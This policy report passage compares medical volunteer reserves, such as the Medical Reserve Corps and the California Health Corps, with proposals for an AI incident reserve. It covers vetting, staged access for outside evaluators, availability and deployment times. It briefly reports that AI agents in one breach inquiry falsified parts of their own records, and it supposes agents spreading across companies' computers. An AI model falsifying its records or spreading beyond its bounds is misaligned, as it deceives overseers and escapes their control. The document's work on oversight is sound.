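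This resembles the hospital principle, except that a volunteer surgeon gets provisional trust because there is an emergency, while METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year before it got this level of access, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A reserve could do the same by giving Chen small, low-risk jobs at a company in ordinary times, so that the company already knows her when a crisis comes.

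On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Evaluators may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo is sending six people for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organizations but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's promise because they don't provide employee-level access.

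Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI against rumor and misunderstanding, but in an investigation it would also make it harder to use an employee's account of something that isn't in the logs.

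Employees also need to know what they may tell an outsider. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), though OpenAI disputes this. Staff who have heard about the dismissals may be slow to answer Chen's questions. Anthropic has told its employees that, outside the excluded categories, they can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. A host should give its staff similar written instructions before any reservist arrives.

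The company still chooses whom to admit. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between companies and evaluators, who have no uniform rules to rely on. Hospitals choose their volunteers too, but a patient whom one hospital can't treat may be able to go to another. If an AI company turns Chen away, Chen can't examine its logs elsewhere because nobody else has them.

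### Provisional access when theft is permanent

A hospital's 72-hour rule would be dangerous if an AI company copied it directly. The rule limits how long an unverified person can work, which makes sense when the possible harm grows with each patient she sees. At an AI company, she could steal a model before anyone discovered, on the third day, that she had lied about her employer.

An AI company could still apply the principle by limiting what a provisional reservist can access. Suppose there is a 1-in-200 chance that she is dishonest. By the rule from the discussion of background checks, giving her access makes sense only if the harm she could do if dishonest is less than 199 times the good she would do if honest. Access to edited logs might well pass that test, while access to a copy of the model's weights could easily fail it.

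A company might therefore set up stages like these:

| Illustrative stage | What the host has confirmed | What the reservist can do | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | Her photo ID matches her registry entry, her employer confirms her job, and she has signed confidentiality terms | Read edited logs | Host's computer, with no phone, internet or way to copy files |
| Next few days | She has a recent background check and no serious conflict of interest | Read full logs, question staff and send test requests to the model | The host records her computer activity |
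| Only if the task requires it | She has passed a full investigation | Work on systems that hold the weights | Two employees must approve each step, and nobody can export the files alone |

Chen would move to the next stage when a check was complete. If her background check was late, she would stay at the first stage even after 72 hours. If a registry already had recent results, she could start at the second stage on the first day.

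The Hugging Face inquiry suggests that investigators can do a lot without the most dangerous file, the model's weights. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed most of the attack from transcripts and messages, and never ran the main model. But the inquiry is weak evidence that provisional access is safe. It involved three people from organizations well known in the field, and their report doesn't test whether one of them could have taken secrets out. Preventing investigators from copying files also wouldn't stop them from remembering a valuable idea. Losing an idea is probably less harmful than losing the weights, but Anthropic takes the risk seriously enough to keep the design of its models from METR.

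Too little access also has risks. Wijk and colleagues learned only after their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their records, which they found in at least 96 transcripts. If OpenAI had stopped at about the first 285 transcripts, it would have protected more of its secrets but published a less accurate account of what went wrong. A host should therefore be stricter about what reservists can copy than about what they can read.

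Hospital-style supervision is harder to apply at an AI company. A volunteer surgeon and the doctor supervising her both want the patient to recover, but an employee who supervises Chen works for the company she is investigating and may want her to find less. Other employees may also avoid criticizing their managers in front of a colleague. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, which seems compatible with strict security because the company can monitor the computer Chen uses to read its logs without sitting in on her interviews.

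## Availability: how many registered people can actually come

A company that is ready to let Dr. Chen read its logs still needs her to come, and she may be ill, unwilling or busy with an emergency at her own employer. The same is true of the Fresno nurse. Her entry in California's registry shows only the first of these five things:

- Registered: she signed up at some point.
- Current: her license is valid, her checks are recent and her phone number works.
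- Willing: she would accept this particular job, with its dates, place and dangers.
- Released: her hospital can spare her, or she has the time off.
- Deployed: a host has accepted her and she is at work.

Officials tend to announce the number registered because it is easy to count, but a hospital benefits only from the people deployed.

### Surveys of volunteers

Mississippi's health department emailed an anonymous online survey to every Medical Reserve Corps (MRC) volunteer registered in the state's system as of September 2014. According to *Mississippi Medical Reserve Corps* (2017), about 15 percent of those surveyed said they would be available and able to deploy within 24 hours. At that rate, a 200-member unit could expect about 30 volunteers on the first day.

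Respondents also said what would affect their decision. About 61 percent named the risk to their own health, 59 percent the length of the deployment, and 55 percent the security of the area. Two-thirds said that a long deployment would hurt them financially. Planners can ease most of these worries, for instance by offering shorter shifts and explaining in advance how they will protect people.

The 15 percent figure could be too high. The study's abstract gives neither the number of respondents nor the response rate, and people who ignore a survey from the health department are probably less likely to answer its call for help. Promising to come is also easier than coming. But more people could presumably come within a week than within a day, so the figure is more discouraging for an earthquake than for a pandemic.

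Willingness also depends on the emergency. *Assessment of medical reserve corps volunteers' emergency response willingness* presented volunteers with four scenarios, including a weather disaster and a flu pandemic, and asked how threatening they found each one and how effective they thought they could be. A nurse who would work in a storm shelter might refuse to work in a flu ward. Mississippi volunteers who had trained or deployed before felt more confident about responding, though keen volunteers may be more likely to train in the first place.

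### California's Health Corps

The COVID-19 pandemic tested how many volunteers would follow through. On March 30, 2020, Governor Gavin Newsom asked health workers to join a new California Health Corps, and 34,000 people signed up in the first 48 hours. A month later, Thompson (2020) reported that most enlistees were not eligible (*Most enlistees not eligible to join California Health Corps*). The corps had dwindled by the following January, and VOA's *California is Desperate, but Volunteer Health Corps Dwindles* gives the figures.

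| | May 1, 2020 | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up | 93,000 | 95,000 |
| Had a valid license | About 33,000 | About a third |
| Cleared to take part | 4,900 | About 4,600 |
| Joined | – | 850 |
| Working at the time | 233 | 14 |

Vetting removed most of the names, but California probably didn't lose much help as a result. About 60,000 of the people who signed up had no valid license for their specialty, so they couldn't have done the work the state needed. Another 20,000 or so never filled in the application, even after a reminder. A registry that checked licenses as people joined would have produced a smaller, more accurate count from the start.

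In the spring, the main problem was weak demand. Californians stayed home early, and the expected wave of patients did not come. The 233 people at work on May 1 were at an emergency hospital in a Sacramento arena. The state had been paying them for more than a week, although the hospital had no patients. It went on to treat nine patients in ten weeks, with a staff of about 250.

By January, California's hospitals urgently needed staff. The state wanted 3,000 temporary medical workers and had about a third of them, only 14 of whom came from the corps. The state hospital association said some members lacked the high-level training that hospitals needed at the time. Others were no longer available. Joanne Spetz, who studies the health workforce at the University of California, San Francisco, told the Associated Press that medical students had returned to class and clinic staff to work, while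 retirees may have found safer ways to help.

The state may also have contacted members poorly. Charles Moore, a retired doctor who had worked at the arena, said he had since received only impersonal mass emails and might have considered a specific request. A spokesman replied that staff contacted members individually every day. The agency running the program had admitted in June that the first rush of applicants overwhelmed it. Theresa Gonzales, a manager there, recalled in Juvare's *Mass Recruiting and Deployment of Volunteers during COVID-19* that two people had done all the onboarding at first, sometimes flying from site to site. They also had to find out who had intensive care experience, because "a nurse isn't just a nurse". Juvare sells registry software, so it has an interest in showing how hard this work is without such software.

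The figure of 14 describes a single point in time and makes the corps look worse than it was. The corps sent about 300 people to long-term care facilities early in the pandemic, used 450 in the summer, and sent 530 to hospitals and nursing homes in the fall. Those numbers add up to more than the 850 who joined, so some people probably served more than once.

Still, California got most of its extra staff from outside the Health Corps. In *State of California Deploys Additional 299 Personnel to Enhance COVID-19 Response Efforts*, the governor's emergency office (Cal OES) counted 4,472 people deployed during the winter surge. Of these, 3,635 were contracted staff, 141 belonged to the state's standing medical assistance teams, and 10 came from the Health Corps. Pay alone doesn't explain the gap, because the state paid corps members too. Staffing agencies had the advantage of knowing who wanted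 to travel and what each person could do.

### New York's volunteer portal

In the spring of 2020, New York had more patients than its hospitals could easily handle. The state contacted about 600,000 active and 59,000 inactive health professionals. By April 1 at least 82,000 people had volunteered, but few had reached the field, according to PBS NewsHour's *Call for virus volunteers yields army of health care workers* (2020).

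In *Testimony on the Hospital Response to COVID-19*, Kenneth Raske (2020), president of the Greater New York Hospital Association, told state legislators that the state's online portal listed about 95,000 medical professionals by April 21. More than 12,000 of them had been matched with hospitals and nursing homes, but nobody seems to know how many worked. Facilities picked people directly from the list, and state officials couldn't tell Thompson how many the facilities were using.

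Here the losses came mostly from poor matching. Demand was overwhelming, and although Raske described the people on the list as licensed, hospitals most needed critical care nurses and respiratory therapists. Many volunteers weren't suited to intensive care, and many were at high risk from the virus. The state also had to add search filters after hospitals complained that they couldn't find specialists such as dialysis nurses. It opened the portal to hospitals in stages from early April, and the number of patients peaked on April 12.

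Some volunteers hesitated over money. ProPublica's *New York Wants Health Workers to Join the Fight Against COVID-19* describes a woman named Baer who would have had to pay nearly $8,000 under her insurance plan if she fell ill. An official at one public hospital told her by phone that the city's public hospitals would cover her care, but she had nothing in writing and was still weighing the risk.

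Hospitals filled many gaps with their own staff. Because they had canceled elective procedures, they could retrain clinic nurses for the wards and have physical therapists turn COVID-19 patients onto their stomachs. These employees already had credentials at the hospital and knew its routines. Hospitals also hired agency nurses at $150 an hour or more.

Narrower requests seem to have worked better than the huge list. The city's public hospital system, NYC Health + Hospitals, ran its own portal for doctors and other providers, and recruited, credentialed and onboarded 1,000 of them in the weeks after April 1. The city's MRC unit asked hospitals what staff they needed and referred suitable volunteers. By late May, about 2,000 of the unit's volunteers had contracts with health organizations, including 115 mortuary workers at 27 hospitals. The hospital association recruited for mortuary work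 through funeral directors' and veterinary groups.

Those 2,000 people equal about 15 percent of the roughly 13,000 members the unit had the following January, according to Undark's *With Mass Vaccination, Medical Volunteers Face a New Test*. The match with Mississippi's 15 percent is partly luck, since New York's volunteers had about two months to start work rather than 24 hours. But both figures suggest that planners should expect only a small fraction of the people on their lists to come.

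### Estimating the pool

A planner can estimate how many people will be free to come by multiplying:

Available pool = registered × share current × share of those willing × share of those released

Suppose a registry has 1,000 nurses. If 80 percent are current, 800 remain. If 50 percent of those are willing to take the job, 400 remain. If employers release 40 percent of the willing, the pool is 160:

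1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 160

These percentages are invented, but a registry could measure them with practice calls. Each one has to be a share of the people left after the previous step. Mississippi's 15 percent, for example, seems to combine willingness with being free to leave, so a planner who used it should not also multiply by the release rate.

The 160 nurses are available but not yet deployed. If the hospital needs intensive care nurses and only a quarter of them qualify, it has 40 to choose from and may turn some of those down, which is roughly what happened in New York.

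The registry can also use the formula to decide what to fix. If it persuaded employers to release 60 percent of willing nurses instead of 40, the pool would grow from 160 to 240. Adding the same 80 people through recruitment would mean registering another 500. An afternoon of calls to hospital managers might therefore help more than an advertising campaign.

A registry with these rates would need 125 members to produce 20 nurses on average, but it would fall short nearly half the time. The true risk is worse because volunteers tend to become unavailable for the same reasons at the same time. A frightening new disease makes many of them unwilling to come, and full hospitals stop releasing staff. If the release rate dropped to 10 percent in a pandemic, the original pool of 160 would shrink to 40. Planners should therefore estimate availability separately for each kind of emergency.

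### Counting the same nurse twice

The Fresno nurse might be counted in her hospital's surge plan, her county's MRC unit, the state registry and a federal disaster team. Each organization could count on her, but she can work for only one at a time. Under the federal guidelines, registries collect volunteers' other memberships for this reason, but the information helps only if she keeps it up to date and planners compare their rosters.

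Suppose a Fresno hospital lists 200 nurses for emergencies and the registry lists 150 from the same area, with 60 nurses on both lists. A county that added the lists together would expect 350 nurses, but there are only 290. If the emergency is in Fresno, the hospital will keep the 60 nurses on both lists, so the registry can offer only 90, even before anyone declines.

The overlap matters less if the disaster is far away. During a hurricane in Louisiana, the Fresno hospital may be quiet enough to lend the nurse for two weeks. In a pandemic, moving her from one full hospital to another doesn't increase the total number of nurses working, though it may still help if the second hospital is much worse off.

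A crisis can also free health workers from their usual jobs. New York's hospitals had clinic staff to spare because they had stopped elective procedures, and many of California's early volunteers worked at clinics that had closed. Those clinics had reopened by winter, so a release rate measured in April would have been far too high for January.

Employers face little legal pressure to give volunteers time off to serve. In a survey for NACCHO's *Rising to the Challenge*, only 1 percent of MRC unit leaders reported that their volunteers had reemployment rights (the right to return to their jobs) in a declared emergency. A nurse whose manager refuses may have to choose between volunteering and keeping her job. In the same survey, 29 percent of unit leaders reported that their volunteers had workers' compensation.

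### When every AI company needs its own experts

Getting employers to release people could be an even bigger problem for AI reservists. An incident at one company, such as the Hugging Face breach, leaves experts at other companies fairly free to help, though some would have conflicts of interest. But if attackers found a way around the safeguards of every major model, or AI agents were spreading through many companies' computers, Chen's employer and those of nearly everyone else on the list would want their own staff at work that weekend.

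A reserve of 300 people with the same rates as the nurses could supply 300 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 48 people for an incident at one company. If a crisis hit the whole industry and employers released only 10 percent, the reserve could supply 12 people, or three per specialty if they were spread evenly over four specialties. A host might have to exclude one of those three for owning a competitor's stock.

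Double counting has already begun with METR, which led the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, has six people inside Anthropic, and has signed an agreement with OpenAI. A government reserve that listed METR's staff would be relying on the same small organization again. The reserve should still list them, because they have exactly the experience a host would want, but it should record who has first claim on them.

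University researchers and people who recently left AI companies might find it easier to come, but they may be less familiar with current systems. A reserve could also ask employers for a specific promise, such as releasing two people for two weeks unless the employer's own systems are affected. That would be more useful than a general statement of support, though whether anyone used it would depend partly on pay and job protection. If the host doesn't need them on site, some experts could help from home for a few hours a day, which a bedside nurse can't do.

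Another limit is how many volunteers the host organization can use. In the spring of 2020, New York State invited private-sector technologists to work unpaid alongside state staff for 30 to 90 days. Route Fifty (2020) reports that 7,300 volunteers and 3,500 organizations expressed interest, and that the effort produced 19 projects and about 25,000 hours of work. That is equivalent to about 52 people working full time for 12 weeks. The state put the savings at about $14 million, so the projects may well have been worthwhile, but the number of offers had little to do with how many people the state could use. An AI reserve could similarly have hundreds of willing generalists and still lack the few people who understand a particular failure.

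### Keeping a registry usable

People move, change jobs and lose interest, so a registry becomes outdated unless somebody does the routine work of maintaining it. In early 2021, 461 of 763 MRC unit leaders completed the NACCHO survey. Of their units, 97 percent verified medical credentials, 97 percent trained their volunteers, and about two-thirds ran background checks on every volunteer.

The median unit had an operating budget of $2,500 in 2020, and a third of units had no current source of funding. About 78 percent of unit leaders held paid positions, but only a third spent 15 or more hours a week running the unit. When NACCHO asked what had hindered their response to COVID-19, about two in five leaders named a shortage of staff.

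It is also hard to keep volunteers interested if nobody calls on them. Ilana Nossel, a New York psychiatrist, joined the MRC after Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012. She told Undark that her first chance to volunteer came in January 2021, at a vaccination site. MRC units reported 820,000 hours of work in the 2020 fiscal year, or about four hours for each of the network's roughly 200,000 members. Many units try to keep people involved between disasters with routine public health work.

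The corps now has more than 260,000 volunteers in about 717 units (ASPR, *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*). ASPR reported almost 300,000 in 2025, so the corps may have shrunk since the pandemic, or units may have removed people who had stopped responding. New York City's unit has over 15,000 members (NYC Medical Reserve Corps, *New York City Medical Reserve Corps*).

Before the pandemic, federal support fell from $10 million or $11 million a year to about $6 million. Congress added $100 million in its 2021 relief law, but the regular budget stayed small, at $6.24 million in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, or about $24 per volunteer. Local and state health departments, which house most of the units and often provide their staff, cover much of the remaining cost.

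Even that money is insecure. NACCHO reported that the president's fiscal 2026 budget request would have eliminated the program, but Congress kept it at $6.24 million. The fiscal 2027 request again proposes ending its federal funding. Local units could survive without that funding because the federal government doesn't run them, but those that depend on federal grants would have trouble paying for training or a coordinator.

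An AI reserve would cost far more per person than the MRC. A new Top Secret clearance alone costs over 200 times what the federal government spends on an MRC volunteer in a year, and the reserve would also have to update its tests as models change. If it went five years without a crisis, its budget would be vulnerable to cuts. The small jobs between crises that help companies get to know reservists would also give the reserve results to report. Its coordinator would learn from them which reservists still respond when called and which employers actually release them.

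## Whether advance verification shortened deployment

States built their registries partly to save time. How much time the registries save depends on what else a volunteer has to wait for, and the health systems' records rarely show how long anyone waited.

Deployment time here means the time from a host's request for help to a volunteer's first useful work. It includes the wait to be contacted, which lasted hours for the Fresno nurse. It ends at useful work rather than arrival because the staff of California's arena hospital were on site for days without patients.

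### Why removing a step may save nothing

Suppose a hospital in Nevada asks for the nurse, and four things have to happen before she can treat anyone. The times are invented:

- Somebody checks her credentials: 3 days.
- Nevada recognizes her California license: 5 days.
- The hospital approves her: 2 days.
- She travels: 2 days.

If each step has to wait for the one before it, the volunteer starts work after 3 + 5 + 2 + 2 = 12 days. If a registry has already checked her credentials and a standing law recognizes her license, only the hospital's approval and the journey remain, and she starts after 2 + 2 = 4 days.

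But the registry, the state and the hospital are different offices, so they could work on her case at the same time. She would then leave after 5 days, when the slowest of them finished, and start work after 7. Checking her credentials in advance would not let her start sooner, because Nevada would still take 5 days to recognize her license.

| | Nothing done in advance | Credentials checked in advance | Credentials and license recognition both settled in advance |
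|---|---|---|---|
| One step after another | 12 days | 9 days | 4 days |
| Credentials, license and approval at the same time, then travel | 7 days | 7 days | 4 days |

The registry does the same three days of work in both rows, but it shortens deployment by three days in one and not at all in the other. People start work sooner only if the longest chain of steps, which project planners call the "critical path", gets shorter.

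Emergency rules can shorten the time to deployment without a registry. If Nevada's governor waived the licensing rules, recognizing an unregistered nurse's license might take a day. If the hospital granted her disaster privileges, it could verify her license after she started, so the check would no longer delay her. She would then wait 4 days, 2 for the hospital's approval and 2 for travel, the same as a nurse whom the registry had fully checked.

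The example leaves out queues, which are probably the best argument for checking people early. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer on the first day and the state can verify 100 a day. The last volunteer waits ten days, even if each check takes only a few minutes. If the state had already verified 800 of them, the queue would last two days. Such backlogs do happen. In a 2025 review, GAO reported that MRC units asked for help with the influx of volunteers during the pandemic, and that ASPR provided staff to help process applications.

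### What happened when the corps first deployed nationally

The most direct evidence comes from *Assessment of the Medical Reserve Corps Program* (Kaydos-Daniels, Rojas-Smith and colleagues, 2007), an evaluation by the research institute RTI International for the federal government. The researchers interviewed 11 people from federal agencies and national organizations, then 34 others connected with six Medical Reserve Corps units.

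More than 600 volunteers from 105 units went to the areas hit by Hurricane Katrina. Federal officials had to verify the credentials of volunteers whose units hadn't already done so. The others needed no further check and were "immediately deployable".

So advance verification removed a step, but the evaluation doesn't record how long that step took or how much sooner the verified volunteers started work. A "deployable" volunteer may still be waiting for an assignment or a flight. Even exact times would be hard to interpret, because a unit that verified its members early was probably better organized in other ways too. Both groups also belonged to the MRC, so comparing them wouldn't show whether registered volunteers were faster than spontaneous ones.

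The interviews have other weaknesses. Most took place in early 2007 and covered events from 2002 to 2005, and Kaydos-Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that memory probably affected the answers. The six units were chosen for variety, so they don't represent the whole corps. Unit coordinators suggested which volunteers and partner organizations to interview and may have favored people who thought well of the unit.

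Most of the people interviewed remembered the activation process as very smooth. The exceptions are more informative, because they show what held up volunteers:

- One unit had no arrangement for answering messages after hours. When the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) asked for volunteers one evening, nobody was available to respond until the next day.
- Another unit never managed to deploy volunteers effectively. According to one person, its state's mutual aid agreements "broke down", and the unit couldn't get an assurance that its volunteers would have a specific job in a specific place.
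- In the Gulf region, one unit's volunteers waited for a call while hundreds of evacuees arrived in their community. County officials never activated them.

In the Gulf case, officials and local hospitals had serious doubts about the local volunteers, most of whom were retired health professionals. Meanwhile, scores of Medical Reserve Corps (MRC) volunteers were arriving from other states. Some of the local volunteers eventually gave up waiting and worked through other organizations.

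A registry could have confirmed every license in that unit without getting anyone to work sooner, because the county didn't trust the volunteers' training and abilities. Another unit had anticipated this problem and required all its volunteers to train in the local hospital's emergency room, where they could get to know the staff and procedures. This training probably did more to speed up the hospital's decision than another license check would have.

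One person compared MRC members with other volunteers in the same disaster. This person understood from a debriefing that MRC members had known where they were going and what they would do, while other groups "didn't have a clue". This secondhand impression is about how well people were briefed rather than how fast they arrived.

### Counting volunteers instead of days

Later studies covered many more units but got no closer to measuring deployment speed. In 2012, researchers combined interviews with 17 people, federal data on all 982 MRC units, and a survey of unit coordinators. Only 201 coordinators (about 20 percent) replied, and their units were larger than average.

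Of those 201 units, 115 had responded to a real emergency and 35 had sent volunteers outside their own area. Coordinators rated the success of these outside deployments 4.4 out of 5 on average. That is encouraging, but the rating does not measure how quickly volunteers were deployed.

Of the 35, nineteen reported barriers to deployment. Transportation and volunteers' availability were each a problem for 58 percent of the nineteen, while funding and a lack of guidance on working with other responders were each a problem for 53 percent. A license check wouldn't have removed any of these barriers. In describing the corps, the researchers wrote that MRC volunteers can deploy quickly because units verify them beforehand, but they hadn't tested this. Very few units had worked inside hospitals, where credentials matter most, so the survey is particularly weak evidence on whether early verification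 gets a nurse onto a ward sooner.

For its 2020 report, GAO analyzed ASPR's national database and examined how units in Alabama, California, New Mexico and North Carolina responded to particular emergencies. The units' reports covered how many volunteers deployed, what they did and how many hours they worked. One unit, for example, sent four volunteers a day for three days to a drive-through COVID-19 testing site. These figures don't show how long the site waited for volunteers after requesting them.

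The database did not include the status of volunteers' licenses or credentials, so GAO could not have used it to compare verified and unverified volunteers. Units reported their own numbers, and ASPR did not independently confirm them.

ASPR's own reports have larger totals, but these don't measure how quickly volunteers deployed either. In fiscal 2020, MRC units carried out 16,584 activities and devoted about 650,000 hours to COVID-19, according to ASPR's *Medical Reserve Corps Network Highlights*. They recorded more than 22,000 activities in 2021. ASPR valued the corps' work on the pandemic through March 2022 at over $131 million, using typical hourly wages. The corps clearly did a great deal of useful work, but an hour at a vaccination clinic counts the same in these totals whether the volunteer came the next day or the next month.

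The date a unit entered its data wouldn't help either. ASPR (2021) took its 2020 figures from the activity database on January 9, 2021, and warned that some units might have added 2020 activities after that date.

Some of the basic numbers are also doubtful. GAO's 2025 review found that 281 of 678 units, or 41 percent, reported exactly the same number of volunteers every year from 2020 to 2023. This is hard to believe, given that one Illinois unit grew from 200 volunteers to about 2,000 and then shrank to about 220 during the same period. A unit that doesn't know how many members it has probably can't reconstruct how quickly they responded three years ago.

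### Drills and deadlines

Two of the six units that Kaydos-Daniels and colleagues studied held response drills about once a month to see how many volunteers would respond and how quickly. The evaluation's findings don't include the results of these drills. Two of the six units had never held a drill in which volunteers practiced deploying.

Users of one company's volunteer management software took part in a larger exercise every October. Juvare's *Preparedness leaders are your volunteers prepared for emergency situations* describes it as a coast-to-coast exercise to evaluate readiness. Such software can easily record when the Fresno nurse answers a message. But she could answer within a minute and still be four days away from treating her first patient, so such a drill needs to keep tracking volunteers after they reply.

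Law Insider's *Volunteer Management* reproduces a list of 2014 to 2016 performance measures from the Public Health Emergency Preparedness program, through which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention funds health departments. One measure is the proportion of volunteers who deployed to an incident within a set time. Another is the number of minutes the health department's own emergency leaders took to report for duty.

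A good score on the volunteer measure would be evidence that people arrived on time, but not that early verification was the reason. A state could also score well because its volunteers lived nearby or because the state gave them plenty of time to arrive.

An exercise can also make a system look faster than it is by starting the timing too late. When a Wisconsin community needs people from the state's volunteer registry, the state health department (Wisconsin DHS) tells it to file or update a situation report and submit a formal request form. If the community hasn't declared a state of emergency, it is also responsible for the volunteers' liability and workers' compensation coverage, which its lawyers may want to consider before it sends the form. A drill that begins when the registry receives the request would leave out the time these steps take.

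A state could run a much better test fairly cheaply. For example, it could take 200 people who had just joined its registry, verify a random 100 of them immediately, and leave the other 100 until the drill. It would then send everyone the same realistic request and record when each person finished each step and began a task. Random selection should give both groups about the same mix of local people, experienced people and people with helpful employers, so a difference in their average times would be good evidence of how much time early verification saved, at least in a drill.

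### Other reasons volunteers came quickly

Without a test like that, a fast response could have several explanations, the most obvious being that the volunteers were local. After Katrina, Oklahoma's MRC members were working in shelters in their own state within a day, whereas organized medical teams have sometimes taken ten days or more in other disasters. Both groups had been credentialed in advance, so something else, such as distance or red tape, must explain the difference.

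Working together beforehand also helps. On December 30, 2021, the Marshall Fire destroyed more than 1,000 homes in the suburbs of Boulder, Colorado. MRC volunteers deployed at short notice to provide medical assessments and other help in shelters. Their leaders told GAO that they could switch to the fire because units were already responding to the pandemic together and volunteers knew the structure. The volunteers had presumably passed their credential checks too, but the leaders attributed the switch to this experience.

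Many of the pandemic's "pre-registered" volunteers also registered after the pandemic began. In Cuyahoga County, Ohio, the MRC unit grew from 372 members in July 2020 to 2,700 a year later. Nearly 800 members worked at its mass vaccination clinics between January and May 2021, so more than half of them must have joined after July 2020. The unit attributed its success to good relationships with local partners, extra staff to coordinate volunteers, and clear role descriptions. Through one of those relationships, it was able to use the emergency management agency's scheduling software.

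Franklin MRC in western Massachusetts had a similar experience. It had about 325 volunteers and had brought in and trained more than 250 people since March 2020, according to ASPR. These units could check volunteers during the emergency because the pandemic was long and mass vaccination was expected months ahead. A hurricane or the theft of an AI model would leave much less time for checks.

The authorities also relaxed some rules. In one state that GAO visited, MRC volunteers normally had to complete FEMA courses on how to organize an emergency response before they could fully join a unit. Leaders there waived this requirement during the pandemic and later restored it. New volunteers in 2020 therefore had fewer steps to complete than those in 2019, which could have helped units deploy faster even if they verified licenses no sooner. In March 2021, the federal government allowed veterinarians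 licensed in any state to give COVID-19 vaccines in official vaccination efforts nationwide. This gave clinics a new group of vaccinators without any improvement to a registry.

Registries may even have slowed some volunteers down. MRC leaders told GAO that applying through ESAR-VHP was cumbersome, and that verifying applicants was a burden in states whose registries weren't connected to licensing records. This is a good reason to register and verify volunteers before an emergency, but anyone who signs up during one must go through the same process when staff are busiest.

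### Checking the same license twice

Even volunteers who register years ahead may need another credential check when they deploy, since both the federally funded checklist and the guide for MRC units call for one.

How much a second check delays deployment depends on whether other steps must wait for it. In the Nevada example, the nurse could start after 4 days if the registry and the state had done their work in advance. If the registry takes a day to recheck her license and the hospital waits for the result before considering her, she starts after 5 days. If the hospital makes its decision during the recheck, she still starts after 4.

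The second check should usually be faster than the first, because the registry already has her license number and the name on her license. But the first check may not have taken long either. Kaydos-Daniels and colleagues found that units in the mid-2000s could check the licenses of doctors, nurses, physician assistants and pharmacists on licensing boards' websites. For dentists and veterinarians, coordinators phoned the board or had the volunteer fax a copy of the license. If an online check takes ten minutes, doing it in advance saves only ten minutes during deployment, unless thousands of other people are waiting for the same clerk.

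Advance verification probably shortens deployment in some cases, but these studies don't establish how often or by how much. It removed a step for some MRC volunteers after Katrina, and it probably matters most when a state would otherwise have to check thousands of people at once. None of the studies timed registered and spontaneous volunteers in the same event, so they provide no sound comparison between the two. They are also weak evidence that advance verification doesn't save time, because a study that didn't record waiting times could have missed a large improvement.

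### When the longest step takes months

The uncertainty is much smaller for an AI reservist who needs a security clearance. Suppose a foreign government has stolen a model, and Dr. Chen has to read classified intelligence about the theft before she can advise anyone. Her clearance takes 150 days, close to the recent official average for the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases. The other steps take the same invented times as the nurse's: 3 days to check Chen's skills, 5 to agree on legal terms, 2 for the host's approval and 2 for travel. All the steps except travel can happen at the same time.

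| Done before the crisis | Chen's first useful work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Day 152 |
| Skills checked and legal terms agreed | Day 152 |
| Clearance only | Day 7 |
| Clearance, skills and legal terms | Day 4 |

Checking Chen's skills and settling the legal terms early do not speed up her deployment if she still has to wait for a clearance. Getting the clearance early saves 145 days. A three-week crisis would be over long before day 152, so a randomized drill isn't needed to show that this matters. The exact times of the other steps hardly affect the result.

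Preliminary decisions have recently taken 24 days on average, so one might let her begin on day 26, but perhaps without access to the classified files she was called in to read.

The second-check problem is also more serious for clearances than for nursing licenses. If Chen's clearance has lapsed, or another agency reopens her case because of new information, she may lose most of the time she saved. If the agency took 30 days to review her file again, she would start on day 32 instead of day 4, even with everything else done in advance. A reserve should find out before an emergency whether the agencies likely to call Chen would accept her clearance as it stands.

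None of this applies to jobs that don't need a clearance. Reaching an agreement may have taken up to nine days before METR's investigators got access to OpenAI's records. If agreeing on terms took nine days in Chen's case and nothing else took longer, she would start on day 11. Testing her skills in advance wouldn't change that, but signing the agreement in advance would let her start on day 5. For unclassified work, a reserve might save more time by having companies sign a standard access agreement than by putting hundreds of experts through an investigation they may never need.

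## Plans for an AI reserve compared with the health systems

The U.S. government has started planning an AI reserve, and outside groups have proposed their own. All these plans borrow the health registries' main idea of vetting people before a crisis, but most are much less definite about what happens after the vetting.

### The National AI Reserve Corps

The most detailed plan is the National AI Reserve Corps, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and LawAI proposed in November 2025. They argue that the government's existing ways of bringing in outsiders are too narrow for a crisis:

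- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow people from universities and nonprofits and share the cost. It excludes for-profit companies, which employ much of the talent.
- Agencies can appoint outside experts and consultants, but these people may not do work that regular employees already do.
- "Schedule A" appointments, an exception to the normal competitive hiring rules, allow a wider range of work but don't let the agency share the cost with an employer.

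These routes are also slow. They routinely take three to six months, even though the government designed them to be quicker than normal hiring.

Before they were needed, a program office inside a federal agency would recruit experts for the corps from industry, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers such as RAND, along with independent researchers. The office would start the slow process of getting them security clearances as soon as it decided to take them on. They would keep their regular jobs until the office called them up.

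The office would choose people by specialty. LawAI sorts AI security experts into eight categories, including model evaluation, hardware, data forensics and the behavior of many interacting AI agents. An investigation like the one at OpenAI would need experts from that last category.

However, the proposal doesn't describe a test or any other way to confirm that recruits have the specialties they claim. LawAI acknowledges that federal hiring managers may not know enough about AI to judge candidates quickly. The corps could therefore admit people whose skills the government had barely checked, even after spending months investigating their loyalty.

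If the office called up Dr. Chen, she would become a special government employee and could serve for up to 130 days a year. That would make her more like a member of the National Disaster Medical System than a Medical Reserve Corps volunteer. The government would probably pay her on the General Schedule, its standard pay scale, although Congress could authorize a stipend or higher pay.

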